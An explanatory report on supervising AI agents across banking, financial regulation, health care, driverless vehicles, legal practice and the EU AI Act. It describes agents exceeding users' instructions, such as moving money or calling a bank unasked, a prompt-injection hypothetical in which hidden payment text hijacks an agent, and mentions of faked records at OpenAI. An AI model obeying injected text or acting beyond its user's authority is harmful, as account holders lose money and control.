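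Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that examiners may ask whether the staff overseeing agents have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, which an approval log can't show. Knight's technicians had the authority to intervene but not enough information. The framework also covers kill switches for agents that act incorrectly, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

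The framework sets no enforceable standards, so it doesn't require banks to do any of this. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that most of the framework's language concerns what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. It matters in practice because examiners can apply existing risk management requirements with these questions in mind.

### Is an agent like an employee?

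The FSB's June draft suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt personnel controls for them. The final version drops the phrase. According to CNA, firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at the American firm Debevoise & Plimpton, argue for something close to the original idea. They reason that a company has the same legal obligations whether it gives a task to an employee or an agent. They say companies already know how to supervise people who might make mistakes or abuse their position, and should adapt those methods to agents. A company should distinguish between the systems an agent can enter and what it is authorized to do there, as it does for a clerk who can open every customer's file but may change only a few. It should periodically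 test agents that have significant authority. It should also be prepared to respond when an agent exceeds its authority, for example by narrowing its permissions or by retraining, suspending or retiring it.

The comparison is most useful for deciding who is responsible. If a large sum went missing because of a clerk, a bank would also ask who had set the clerk's limits and who was supposed to check the clerk's work. Asking the same questions about an agent keeps the bank from treating the agent's actions as nobody's fault. This also fits Rule 3110, which requires a firm to show that its supervisory system was reasonable. Chandrasekhar and colleagues observe that controls can't rule out misconduct, but that good ones help a firm demonstrate responsible governance when an agent misbehaves.

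It is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do. Ruppert notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A new clerk told to pay every invoice by Friday knows without further instruction not to pay an obvious forgery. Employers also rely heavily on track records. Five years of honest work is good evidence about a person, but the FSB warns, in a passage quoted by PYMNTS, that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or new prompts. After such a change, the agent's past record may no longer be good evidence of how it will behave.

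Personnel controls also work partly because employees care about consequences. The prospect of dismissal deters a person from taking a bribe, but a company has no good reason to expect it to deter an agent. Copies of an agent also share the same faults, so suspending the one that made a bad payment does little to prevent another if two hundred others are running on the same model with the same instructions.

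The Debevoise lawyers avoid most of these problems because they don't rely on personnel methods alone. They want companies to back up written instructions with technical restrictions, approval gates, monitoring and logs, and to test agents by trying to manipulate them into exceeding their authority. Few employers treat their clerks this way. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, also compares agents to staff to argue that risk managers should be more adversarial.

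The two sides therefore disagree more about the label than about controls. A bank that followed all of the Debevoise advice would satisfy much of what the FSB asks for. The danger is that a bank will hear "synthetic employee", give the agent a job description and a line manager, and leave out the technical limits. The FSB was probably right to drop the phrase for that reason.

### What is left for the developer

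None of these rules requires a developer to watch an agent merely because a financial firm uses its model. Under Article 4 of the European trading regulation, an investment firm that buys or outsources its trading software remains fully responsible for complying and must know enough about the software to do so. The FCA likewise says of AI in general, in later guidance summarised in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, that responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The October paper also covers AI embedded in another product, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), so a bank can't defend itself by saying it didn't know its accounting software contained an agent.

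A developer can come under financial regulation because of what its product does. The FCA warns that a business cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. A company whose agent provides payment services, arranges credit or gives financial advice may need a licence, and would then have the duties of a regulated firm.

For everyone else, the bank has to obtain what it needs by contract. It may need the developer's help to explain a bad decision, and it needs to know when the model changes. Steptoe notes that testing a system once may not be enough if a model update or a supplier's modification can change its behaviour. Under the European rule, a firm that can't get this information shouldn't trade with the software. A large bank can probably insist on such terms, but a small broker that buys the same model through a standard online agreement has much less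 bargaining power and the same legal responsibility.

The table sets out who has to watch under each rule or piece of guidance, and what they must be able to do.

| Source | Is it binding? | Who watches | What they watch | How fast | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes, on American brokers | Principals and other supervisors | The firm's business, including trades and correspondence | No general deadline | Whatever the firm's procedures provide |
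| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Yes, on brokers with direct market access | Automated controls, then surveillance staff | Every order, then completed trades | Before the order goes out; trade reports immediately | Must block orders that exceed limits |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Yes, on investment firms that trade by algorithm | The trader in charge and independent risk staff | All algorithmic trading by the firm and by clients using its trading code | In real time, with alerts within five seconds | Must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
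| FSB practices | No | People chosen by the firm | Agents' actions, most closely in higher-risk uses | Before the action, where a trigger applies | Can refuse approval |
| FCA good-practice paper | No new rules, but existing duties apply | Trained oversight staff, under accountable senior managers | How AI systems behave and what happens to customers | Ongoing, with no fixed time | Escalation; the firm decides the rest |
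| OCC framework | No | Bank staff with enough information and authority | Agents, according to the consequences of failure | No fixed time | Examiners may look for kill switches and a practical ability to intervene |

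## Who answers for a customer's own agent in a bank account?

A bank can set strict limits on the agents it runs. It has far less control over a customer's own agent, because it didn't choose the software, never sees her instructions, and may not realise an agent has logged in. If the agent loses her money, she, the bank and the agent's developer may each think one of the others should have prevented it.

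### What the banks found

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (22 October) that major American banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Most cases involved credential sharing, which most banks forbid. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, has publicly confirmed that his firm blocks such agents. He put the number of attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

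The more alarming claims came from unnamed sources, who told Axios that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills gave the example of an agent that called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. She added that the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts and were largely doing what their users had asked.

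Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the Axios report, said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* noted no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Both the allegation and Morgan Stanley's statement are hard to verify because, according to Mills's sources, many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. An action that looked independent may have followed an instruction the bank never saw, and a bank that has noticed no rogue agents may have missed some.

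### Who blocks agents, and who lets them read

Most banks distinguish between an agent that logs in as the customer and one that only reads her data. They prefer open banking for reading data. In open banking, a bank shares account data with an outside company at the customer's request, usually through delegated access. The table draws mainly on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and the Axios report.

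| Institution | Agent logging in as the customer | Read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not allowed | Through open banking companies such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Not allowed | Limited, through certain open banking companies |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Developing connections that cannot move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked, according to unnamed sources | No details reported |
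| Bank of America | Restricted | No details reported |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's risk, but the bank may block any agent | Through open banking connections |

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said his bank was working with AI companies to make sure a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

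Besides security, banks have a financial reason to be cautious about customers' agents. National Law Review reports that checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while an agent could automatically move the money to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Their security concerns may still be valid, but this financial interest is a reason to examine them closely.

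### A request to review, and a $2,000 payment

Suppose a customer gives her bank username and password to an AI agent run by a technology company and asks it to review her spending. The agent logs in, reads three months of transactions, and then sends $2,000 to someone she doesn't know.

Whether the bank owes her a refund depends mainly on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the federal law on electronic payments from consumers' accounts. If the transfer was unauthorised and she reports it promptly, the bank generally must bear all but $50 of the loss. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* explains that the law deliberately placed this liability on banks because thieves might steal the cards and other devices customers used to pay.

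Under section 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorised if

- a person other than the consumer initiated it;
- that person had no actual authority to do so; and
- the consumer received no benefit from it.

The $2,000 transfer seems to qualify. The customer authorised a review and not a payment, and she got nothing for her money.

But the definition excludes a transfer by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" her access device, unless she had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. The official commentary on an older version of the regulation, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, counts PINs and other means of initiating a transfer as access devices. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) expressly includes usernames and passwords. The customer gave the company her password and had not told the bank to stop accepting its transfers, so she would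 probably lose the whole $2,000. If she called the bank at noon and the agent sent another $2,000 that evening, the second transfer would be unauthorised and the bank would have to refund it.

She would still have an argument about the first payment. The commentary covers a consumer who hands over an access device and grants authority to make transfers to someone who then exceeds that authority. This customer granted no authority to make transfers. Her lawyer could argue that the exclusion was meant for people like a relative who may pay the rent but takes too much. The bank would reply that, under the regulation, all that matters is whether she furnished the device. The bank's reading fits the text better, though the result is harsh for someone who only wanted a budget.

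An unnamed person in the industry told Reuters that transfers by a customer's agent "cannot be deemed unauthorized" if the customer shared her credentials, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, is less definite. It says only that the limits on consumers' liability "may not apply" when agents are involved.

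### When the "person" is software

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. In the example, the obvious candidate for the person is the company running the agent, since the customer gave that company her password.

But if she ran an open model on her own computer, no company would have received the password. A court might then treat the agent as her tool and conclude that she made the transfer herself. Or it might conclude that no other person initiated the transfer, so it did not meet the definition of unauthorised. She would bear the loss either way. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, can therefore call the division of risk between customers and banks "sufficiently clear" while acknowledging that the law does not specifically address payments by agents.

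Liability is much less clear if a criminal hijacks the agent. Suppose the description of an incoming payment contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them and sends the criminal $2,000. The criminal is a person, he had no authority, and the customer never gave him her password. If he had tricked her into revealing it, the commentary would treat his transfer as unauthorised, but he only manipulated software that had it. The customer would say that he initiated the transfer, while the bank would say that the agent did, using credentials she had supplied. Rep. Bill Foster raised this kind of concern in June 2026, when he questioned whether there was enough legal certainty about payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to his office's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

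A customer who can't recover her money from the bank may have a claim against the company behind the agent. Goodwin notes that platforms that enable such payments may face claims from customers for breach of contract or for exceeding their authority. Meta offers coverage of up to $1,000 per claim for its agent Muse, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The coverage appears to be for purchases, and even if it extended to bank transfers, it would pay only half of her loss.

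### Terms that make the customer the supervisor

Banks have been rewriting their agreements to put these losses on customers. According to National Law Review, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does under JPMorgan's new terms. National Law Review dates the terms from 1 January 2027, but More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that the new agreement took effect on 27 October.

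Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. According to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests that come through an outside agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you". National Law Review adds that Wells Fargo disclaims any duty to monitor agents' activity. The bank's May agreement did not mention outside AI agents, but it took a similar approach to people a customer appoints to use her account. She was solely responsible for supervising them, and their transactions counted as authorised even if she "did not want or intend" them, unless the law prohibited this.

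There is a good case for such terms. The bank warned the customer not to share her password, had no chance to test the agent, and never saw her instructions to it. As with easy reversals at shops, refunding every mistake could make developers and users careless. Some customers might also blame an agent for payments they made themselves. Other customers would ultimately pay for these refunds.

The case against the terms is that customers are poorly placed to supervise agents. Fowler learned about his eggs only after Operator had bought them, and most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands they were shown. The bank can hold a $2,000 payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it, but it has less financial reason to do so if the customer bears every loss.

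The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also limits the terms, because consumers cannot sign away the rights it gives them. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that banks' warnings do not automatically override federal protections. In the basic $2,000 case, the terms may add little because Regulation E already seems to put the loss on the customer. But if a court decided that a hijacked agent's transfer was unauthorised, the customer should still get a refund, even if the terms called the transfer authorised.

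### The same request with read-only access

Now suppose the customer doesn't share her password but gives the agent delegated access to read her balances and transactions. The agent can still review her spending, but if it tries to send $2,000, the bank's software refuses the request. The restriction works even if the agent misunderstands her or a criminal hijacks it.

Read-only access also improves her legal position. An access device is something the consumer can use to initiate transfers, and a read-only token can't do that. If a fault in the bank's software let the payment through anyway, the bank would struggle to argue that she had furnished an access device.

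The agent could still leak her financial history, and anyone who obtained her account number might try to use it to collect a payment. Customers may also leave access open for longer than they need. Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes* lists choices of six months, one year or "always" for customers who connect their Chase accounts to its budgeting service. Some connections still use passwords, since Mother Jones reports that Muse users often give Plaid their bank login details.

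The bank also may not know that an agent is using the connection. Financial Data Exchange (2026), an industry group that sets standards for sharing financial data, gives the example of a company that replaces its nightly data-collection program with an AI agent. The agent uses the same credentials, so its requests look the same to the bank, but the agent decides which accounts to query and for what dates. With read-only access, it could collect too much data but could not spend money. The change would matter much more if the company had permission to make payments.

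American customers may not be able to insist on such a connection. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation E, would have required banks to share data with companies that customers authorised. According to National Law Review, a court blocked enforcement of the rule, and the bureau is reconsidering who may act for a consumer and whether banks may charge for access.

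### How Britain and the EU differ

The British and EU payment rules both come from a 2015 EU directive. Under them, liability depends on whether the customer consented to the payment, and there is no blanket exclusion for payments made by people she gave her password to. A bank's record that someone used valid credentials does not necessarily prove that she consented. If she did not, the bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day, and she bears at most £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU.

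She can still lose the whole amount if she failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to protect her login details. A bank would probably argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent was deliberate or grossly negligent. The bank would have to prove this, so she has a better chance of a refund than under Regulation E, but no guarantee.

The payment might also never go through. For most online transfers of that size to a new recipient, the bank must check the customer's identity in two ways and tie her approval to the amount and the recipient. An agent with only her password would fail that check, though one that also controlled her phone might pass it.

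Companies that read account data or initiate payments for customers need authorisation and must identify themselves to the bank. If one of them causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the company. A general-purpose assistant that logs in with a customer's password may have no such authorisation. In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, to consider how AI could change retail financial services. Its subject includes AI tools outside financial regulation. If such tools remain unregulated, a customer who uses one to make a payment could lack the protections they would have if a licensed company made the same payment.

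### What the bank can't see

A bank's fraud monitoring can detect signs of an agent even when the agent logs in with the customer's valid details. The customer may appear to be using a new device, connecting from a data centre, or moving through pages faster than a person could. The monitoring can also detect an unusually large payment or a new recipient. The industry source in the Reuters story said that banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using shared credentials.

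Such monitoring is far from complete. In a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud-detection software, 52% of banks could not tell good agent traffic from bad, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. American Banker has also reported that some banks might let an agent that seems well-intentioned take limited actions, such as making a payment of up to $100. That would cap the damage even if the bank didn't know exactly what the customer wanted. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a company recognize when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

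Even if the bank knows that an agent made the $2,000 transfer, it doesn't know why. Several causes are possible, and they would look much the same to the bank. The table applies when the agent's developer also runs the agent.

| Cause | Bank's records | Developer's log | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer told the agent to pay, then denied it | Valid login, $2,000 to a new recipient | Her instruction to pay | Customer |
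| The agent misunderstood a request to review spending | The same | Her request, then a payment she never asked for | Customer |
| Hidden text hijacked the agent | The same | The hidden text and the agent's response to it | Unsettled |
| A criminal's fake agent tricked her into revealing her password | Much the same | Nothing, because the developer's agent was not involved | Bank |

The refund can therefore depend on evidence that the bank doesn't have. This is a problem for the bank as well as the customer, because in court the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised. As with the shirt, the best evidence belongs to a company that may have money at stake. Before the agent sent the payment, only the developer could have compared it with the request to review spending.

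### Should banks let these agents in?

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argues that agents should not have access to financial accounts yet. It mainly worries about prompt injection, in which hostile text takes control of an agent. In a post quoted by FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, it warns that one successful attack could empty an account, and says models' resistance is "not nearly good enough". Even at the 0.09% success rate in Anthropic's coding tests, an attacker who reached a million agents would hijack about 900 of them. The danger is much smaller for an agent with read-only access.

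The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association have recommended voluntary guides to help institutions determine which automated system is acting, what it may do and what records exist, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*.

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, thinks banks should support agents that customers have authorised. He distinguishes these from rogue agents that could carry out cyberattacks, and says most of the activity in the Axios report was customers sharing their credentials. They may have broken their banks' terms, but in his view that was in no way a cyberattack. The distinction is fair, and Mills's own account supports it, since a customer who wants help finding a better interest rate is not attacking her bank. But it doesn't resolve the $2,000 case, in which an authorised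 agent does something the customer never allowed.

Sacks's position is also closer to the banks' than his criticism suggests. He said that banks wanting to limit agents could give them read-only access, and that full access with a customer's credentials is "a different risk category". Most of the banks in the table have set roughly the same limit.

The Treasury has not said who should pay when an agent makes a transfer without permission. Sen. Ruben Gallego put the question to Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary, at her confirmation hearing. She called it "incredibly timely" but declined to take a position, saying that the technology was still developing and many questions were unanswered. She wanted to balance consumers' access to useful tools against the safety of the banking system. Her caution is understandable, since she had not been confirmed and a different agency writes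 Regulation E. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a House committee in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build. Meanwhile, banks are using their own contracts to decide who pays.

In November, two days after California sued OpenAI, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". As NDTV noted, an investigation does not necessarily lead to charges. Mayes declined to name the other companies or the banks her office had contacted, so it isn't clear whether she is investigating customers' own agents, intruders, or both. The developers' logs could help distinguish the two, and criminal investigators may be able to obtain them when a bank cannot.

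## What do health care, driverless vehicles, legal practice and the EU AI Act require?

A company's log may hold the best evidence about a disputed payment, so it matters whether anyone has a duty to read it. Other regulated fields differ widely in who must watch a risky activity and what they must watch for. American hospitals must review records of who opened patients' files. Makers of medical devices must look for patterns of failure across everything they have sold. A company that runs driverless cars in California must stay in contact with each one, and a lawyer must check an assistant's work before relying on it. The EU's AI Act borrows from several of these approaches, but its duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

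### Why hospitals have to read their logs

The HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic patient records in the United States. It binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, and also their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. The rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems containing patient records (45 CFR 164.312(b)), as the federal health department (HHS) explains in its *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017). It also requires procedures to "regularly review" records of that activity, such as audit logs and access reports (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)).

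The recording provision mentions examining, but it doesn't make the review provision redundant. The *Information System Activity Review Overview* from the University of Missouri's health system (MUHC) explains that the recording provision is about what the software can do, while the review provision is about the process of going through the logs. A hospital could buy software with excellent logs and search tools and never look at the logs.

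At Memorial Healthcare System in Florida, the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office still worked, and somebody used it every day from April 2011 to April 2012 without Memorial noticing. HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* reports that 80,000 people were affected. Memorial had policies on who could have access, and its own risk analyses had repeatedly identified the danger between 2007 and 2012, but it didn't regularly review the activity records. HIPAA Journal reports that investigators treated the lack of review as a separate violation, lasting from January 2011 to June 2012.

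The login was valid, so the software accepted it. A reviewer who compared the active accounts with a current staff list could have caught the problem within weeks.

The rule doesn't say how often "regularly" is, so each organisation has to decide that, along with other details. For example, the University of Rhode Island's policy calls for a definition of who will review the records and what activity counts as significant, and for procedures for reporting and preserving that activity. Reviewers should avoid checking their own accounts where possible, and the university must keep documentation of its reviews for at least six years. Such a policy could have helped OpenAI when one of its teams first saw the agents' message board.

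HHS has proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule, but final action has been delayed and is now projected for July 2027 (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). Meanwhile, the existing rule remains fully enforceable (Clark Hill, *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*).

Both provisions already matter for agents. If a hospital uses an agent to summarise patients' files, the agent's activity belongs in the records that the hospital must review. A developer whose servers process those files for the hospital will generally be a business associate and have both duties too. But if a patient downloads her records and gives them to a general-purpose assistant, the assistant's provider is working for her, not the hospital, so HIPAA usually doesn't apply to the provider.

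HIPAA is also a poor model for judging what an agent does with access it is supposed to have. Reviewers mostly look for people opening files they have no legitimate reason to open. If an agent opened the right file and emailed the wrong advice, its access would look normal. A periodic review might find the email, but only after the patient had read it.

### Following a product after its sale

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A nurse watches each infusion, so the manufacturer isn't expected to. The manufacturer's job is to find out how its pumps perform across all the hospitals that use them.

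When a manufacturer learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, Part 803 of the US federal device regulations generally gives it 30 days to report the event. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have reporting duties too, so the manufacturer doesn't depend entirely on complaints.

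The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health within 10, and a serious public health threat within two.

This division of work makes sense because the nurse and the manufacturer can notice different things. If a pump delivers too much of a drug, the nurse can stop it, but she may think she entered the wrong rate. A manufacturer that receives the same report from 40 hospitals can see that the software is at fault. Similarly, the customer who received an unwanted shirt knows of one mistake, while the agent's developer could discover that the agent often treats "find" as "buy". The developer could learn this from a sample of sessions and a good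 complaints system, without watching every purchase as it happens.

The approach depends on people recognising and reporting the failure, which is much harder with a general-purpose agent. A nurse knows which machine is attached to her patient, but the shop in the shirt case didn't know that an agent was involved. A pump also has a specified job, so engineers can tell whether it malfunctioned. It is less clear whether an agent has malfunctioned when a founder tells it to get him a speaking slot and it agrees to a $30,000 fee. A 30-day deadline may suit a fault that appears occasionally in a few thousand pumps, but a faulty model update can reach every customer's agent in a day.

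A few agents will themselves be medical devices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that suggests diagnoses from patients' data, if its intended purpose meets the legal definition of a device. A general assistant usually won't be a medical device, even if someone asks it about a rash, because its maker doesn't offer it for medical purposes.

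### A car that has to stay in contact

California's rules for driverless vehicles come closest to requiring constant supervision by the company behind the vehicle. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a new version on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and those on emergencies on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

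California law places the duties for driverless vehicles on the "manufacturer", which includes a company that installs self-driving technology in a car somebody else built. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for commercial deployment, a manufacturer that wants to run vehicles without a driver must certify that it can continuously monitor each vehicle's status and functionality. It must also monitor the communication link, over a network with a backup, and tell the DMV what data it will monitor and what happens if the link fails. The vehicle must be able to come to a controlled stop when its driving system fails.

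The rule calls for "a system and process", which software can largely provide, and the car makes its own driving decisions, so a person doesn't have to watch every turn. People serve as remote drivers, who can operate the vehicle from elsewhere, or as remote assistants, who help in other ways. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that only remote drivers need a special permit.

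California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing, whose staffing rules also cover deployed vehicles, requires remote drivers and assistants to be able to immobilise a vehicle or bring it to a controlled stop in its path. They must be trained for each type of task they handle. The manufacturer must explain how it decides how many assistants to have available, but the rule doesn't set a minimum number per car.

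Continuous monitoring lets the company notice problems that a car doesn't detect. If assistants could act only when a car requested help, they would miss those problems, which is the same weakness that Operator's purchase confirmations have. For vehicles under 10,001 pounds, the rules also require staff who know the vehicle's situation to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. If officials declare an area off limits, the same rules give the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Banks and shops have no equivalent number to call when somebody's agent misbehaves.

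The rules also require each deployed vehicle to store, in a read-only format, sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be kept for three years. The read-only format guards against faked records like those investigators found at OpenAI.

California used to require companies testing self-driving vehicles to report every "disengagement", meaning any time the self-driving mode switched off, even as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped these reports because they did not provide meaningful safety insights. Companies must now report the cases in which a test driver took over because a failure kept the system from doing its part of the driving reliably. Industry had asked for this change, which gives companies more discretion over what counts as a failure. But the old count probably made careful companies look worse,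 and a regulator that counted how often AI agents stop for approval could do the same.

Supervision also starts strict and loosens with experience. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver in the car, then test without one, and only then apply to operate commercially. Light vehicles need 50,000 miles of testing at each phase. The company must also define the roads and conditions a vehicle is designed for and certify that it can't drive itself anywhere else. This limits the vehicle's scope without relying on it retaining an instruction.

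If something goes wrong later, California's DMV can cut the size of a fleet, its area or its hours, or require a person in the vehicle again. It can suspend a permit immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard. It also requires a manufacturer to prevent a car it has sold from driving itself on public roads until the car has installed the available safety updates. Nobody expects the passenger to supervise the car, whereas Wells Fargo's terms left a customer solely responsible for supervising anyone she appointed to use her account.

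The comparison with driverless cars is weakest on stopping. A stationary car is usually safer than a malfunctioning one that keeps moving, although it can block a fire engine. An agent stopped halfway through moving someone's savings may leave the old account closed and the rent unpaid. A driverless car company also controls the software, the monitoring and the connection to the vehicle, while a start-up's shopping agent depends on several companies for these. A user can run an open model on her own laptop without a permit or a link to anyone supervising it.

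### The lawyer who has to read it

Lawyers have to supervise assistants who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals and outside researchers. Under Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that keep assistants' conduct compatible with lawyers' professional duties. The lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the assistant's conduct is compatible with those duties. States have adopted versions of the Model Rules, which aren't binding on their own, and a lawyer who breaks a state's version can lose her licence.

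The rule also covers a supervisor who learns of misconduct while there is still time to avoid or reduce the harm but fails to take reasonable action. This would be a useful standard for developers. For the OpenAI staff who let the test run continue on 27 June, the result would depend on whether they knew enough and whether their decision was reasonable.

The association applied its rules to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024). Managers must set clear policies on using these tools, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff meet their professional duties when using them. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts and found it accurate, for example, may not have to read every contract it later summarises. The opinion is advisory, and state bars have issued their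 own guidance. Florida's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) compares reviewing an AI tool's work to reviewing a paralegal's, and says a lawyer can't delegate to AI the negotiation of claims or other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgment.

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, is the best-known example of lawyers using AI output without checking it independently. They filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the decisions after the court questioned them. They could have discovered the problem in minutes by looking up the cases in a legal database.

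This form of supervision works because the lawyer can read, correct and sign a brief before it reaches the court. An agent that exchanges emails with the other side may make an offer without producing a draft that anyone has to approve. Unless its software holds outgoing messages, the lawyer can read them only after they are sent. Most people who use agents also lack a lawyer's training and have no licence to lose. The duty applies only to the lawyer, so the developer of the tool need not check the brief.

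### What the EU will require of high-risk agents

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". Its rules cover AI systems generally, and whether the strictest ones apply depends on what a system is for. The Act places duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and sells or runs it under its own name, and on the "deployer", an organisation that uses the system professionally. If a start-up builds a recruitment agent on another company's model, the start-up is the agent's provider and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The model's developer has separate duties, such as giving the start-up technical documentation.

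Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or if its use is on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, creditworthiness, critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement. Nannini and colleagues apply this test to nine common types of agent. Those that screen job applicants are high-risk, as are clinical agents that count as medical devices. Agents that write code, handle customers' refunds, pay invoices or manage someone's email generally are not, unless they feed into one of the listed uses.

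None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. But the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028, as National Law Review reported. When they do apply, the main duties on supervision will be these:

- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works.
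- **Article 19:** the provider must keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months.
- **Article 14:** the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.
- **Article 26:** the deployer must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
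- **Article 72:** the provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime.

Suppose the recruitment agent ranks 300 applicants and starts marking down anyone who took time off to raise children. Article 12 should ensure that a log exists. Under Article 26, the employer's trained staff should watch for such problems, and they would have to stop using the agent and report the problem. Under Article 72, the start-up should look for the same pattern at its other customers. The logging duty resembles HIPAA's recording provision, and the start-up's duty resembles device surveillance.

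Article 26 requires the employer to base its monitoring on the instructions it gets, so the monitoring will be only as good as those instructions. A start-up that wrote vague instructions would leave its customers unsure of what to look for. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, but in April 2026 those on logging and human oversight were still drafts. Nannini and colleagues also found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

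They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes after release cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace those changes, because the provider can't tell whether the agent is still the system it assessed. In the sources they cite, no court or regulator has adopted that reading. But it follows fairly naturally from the Act's requirement for a new assessment after a substantial modification.

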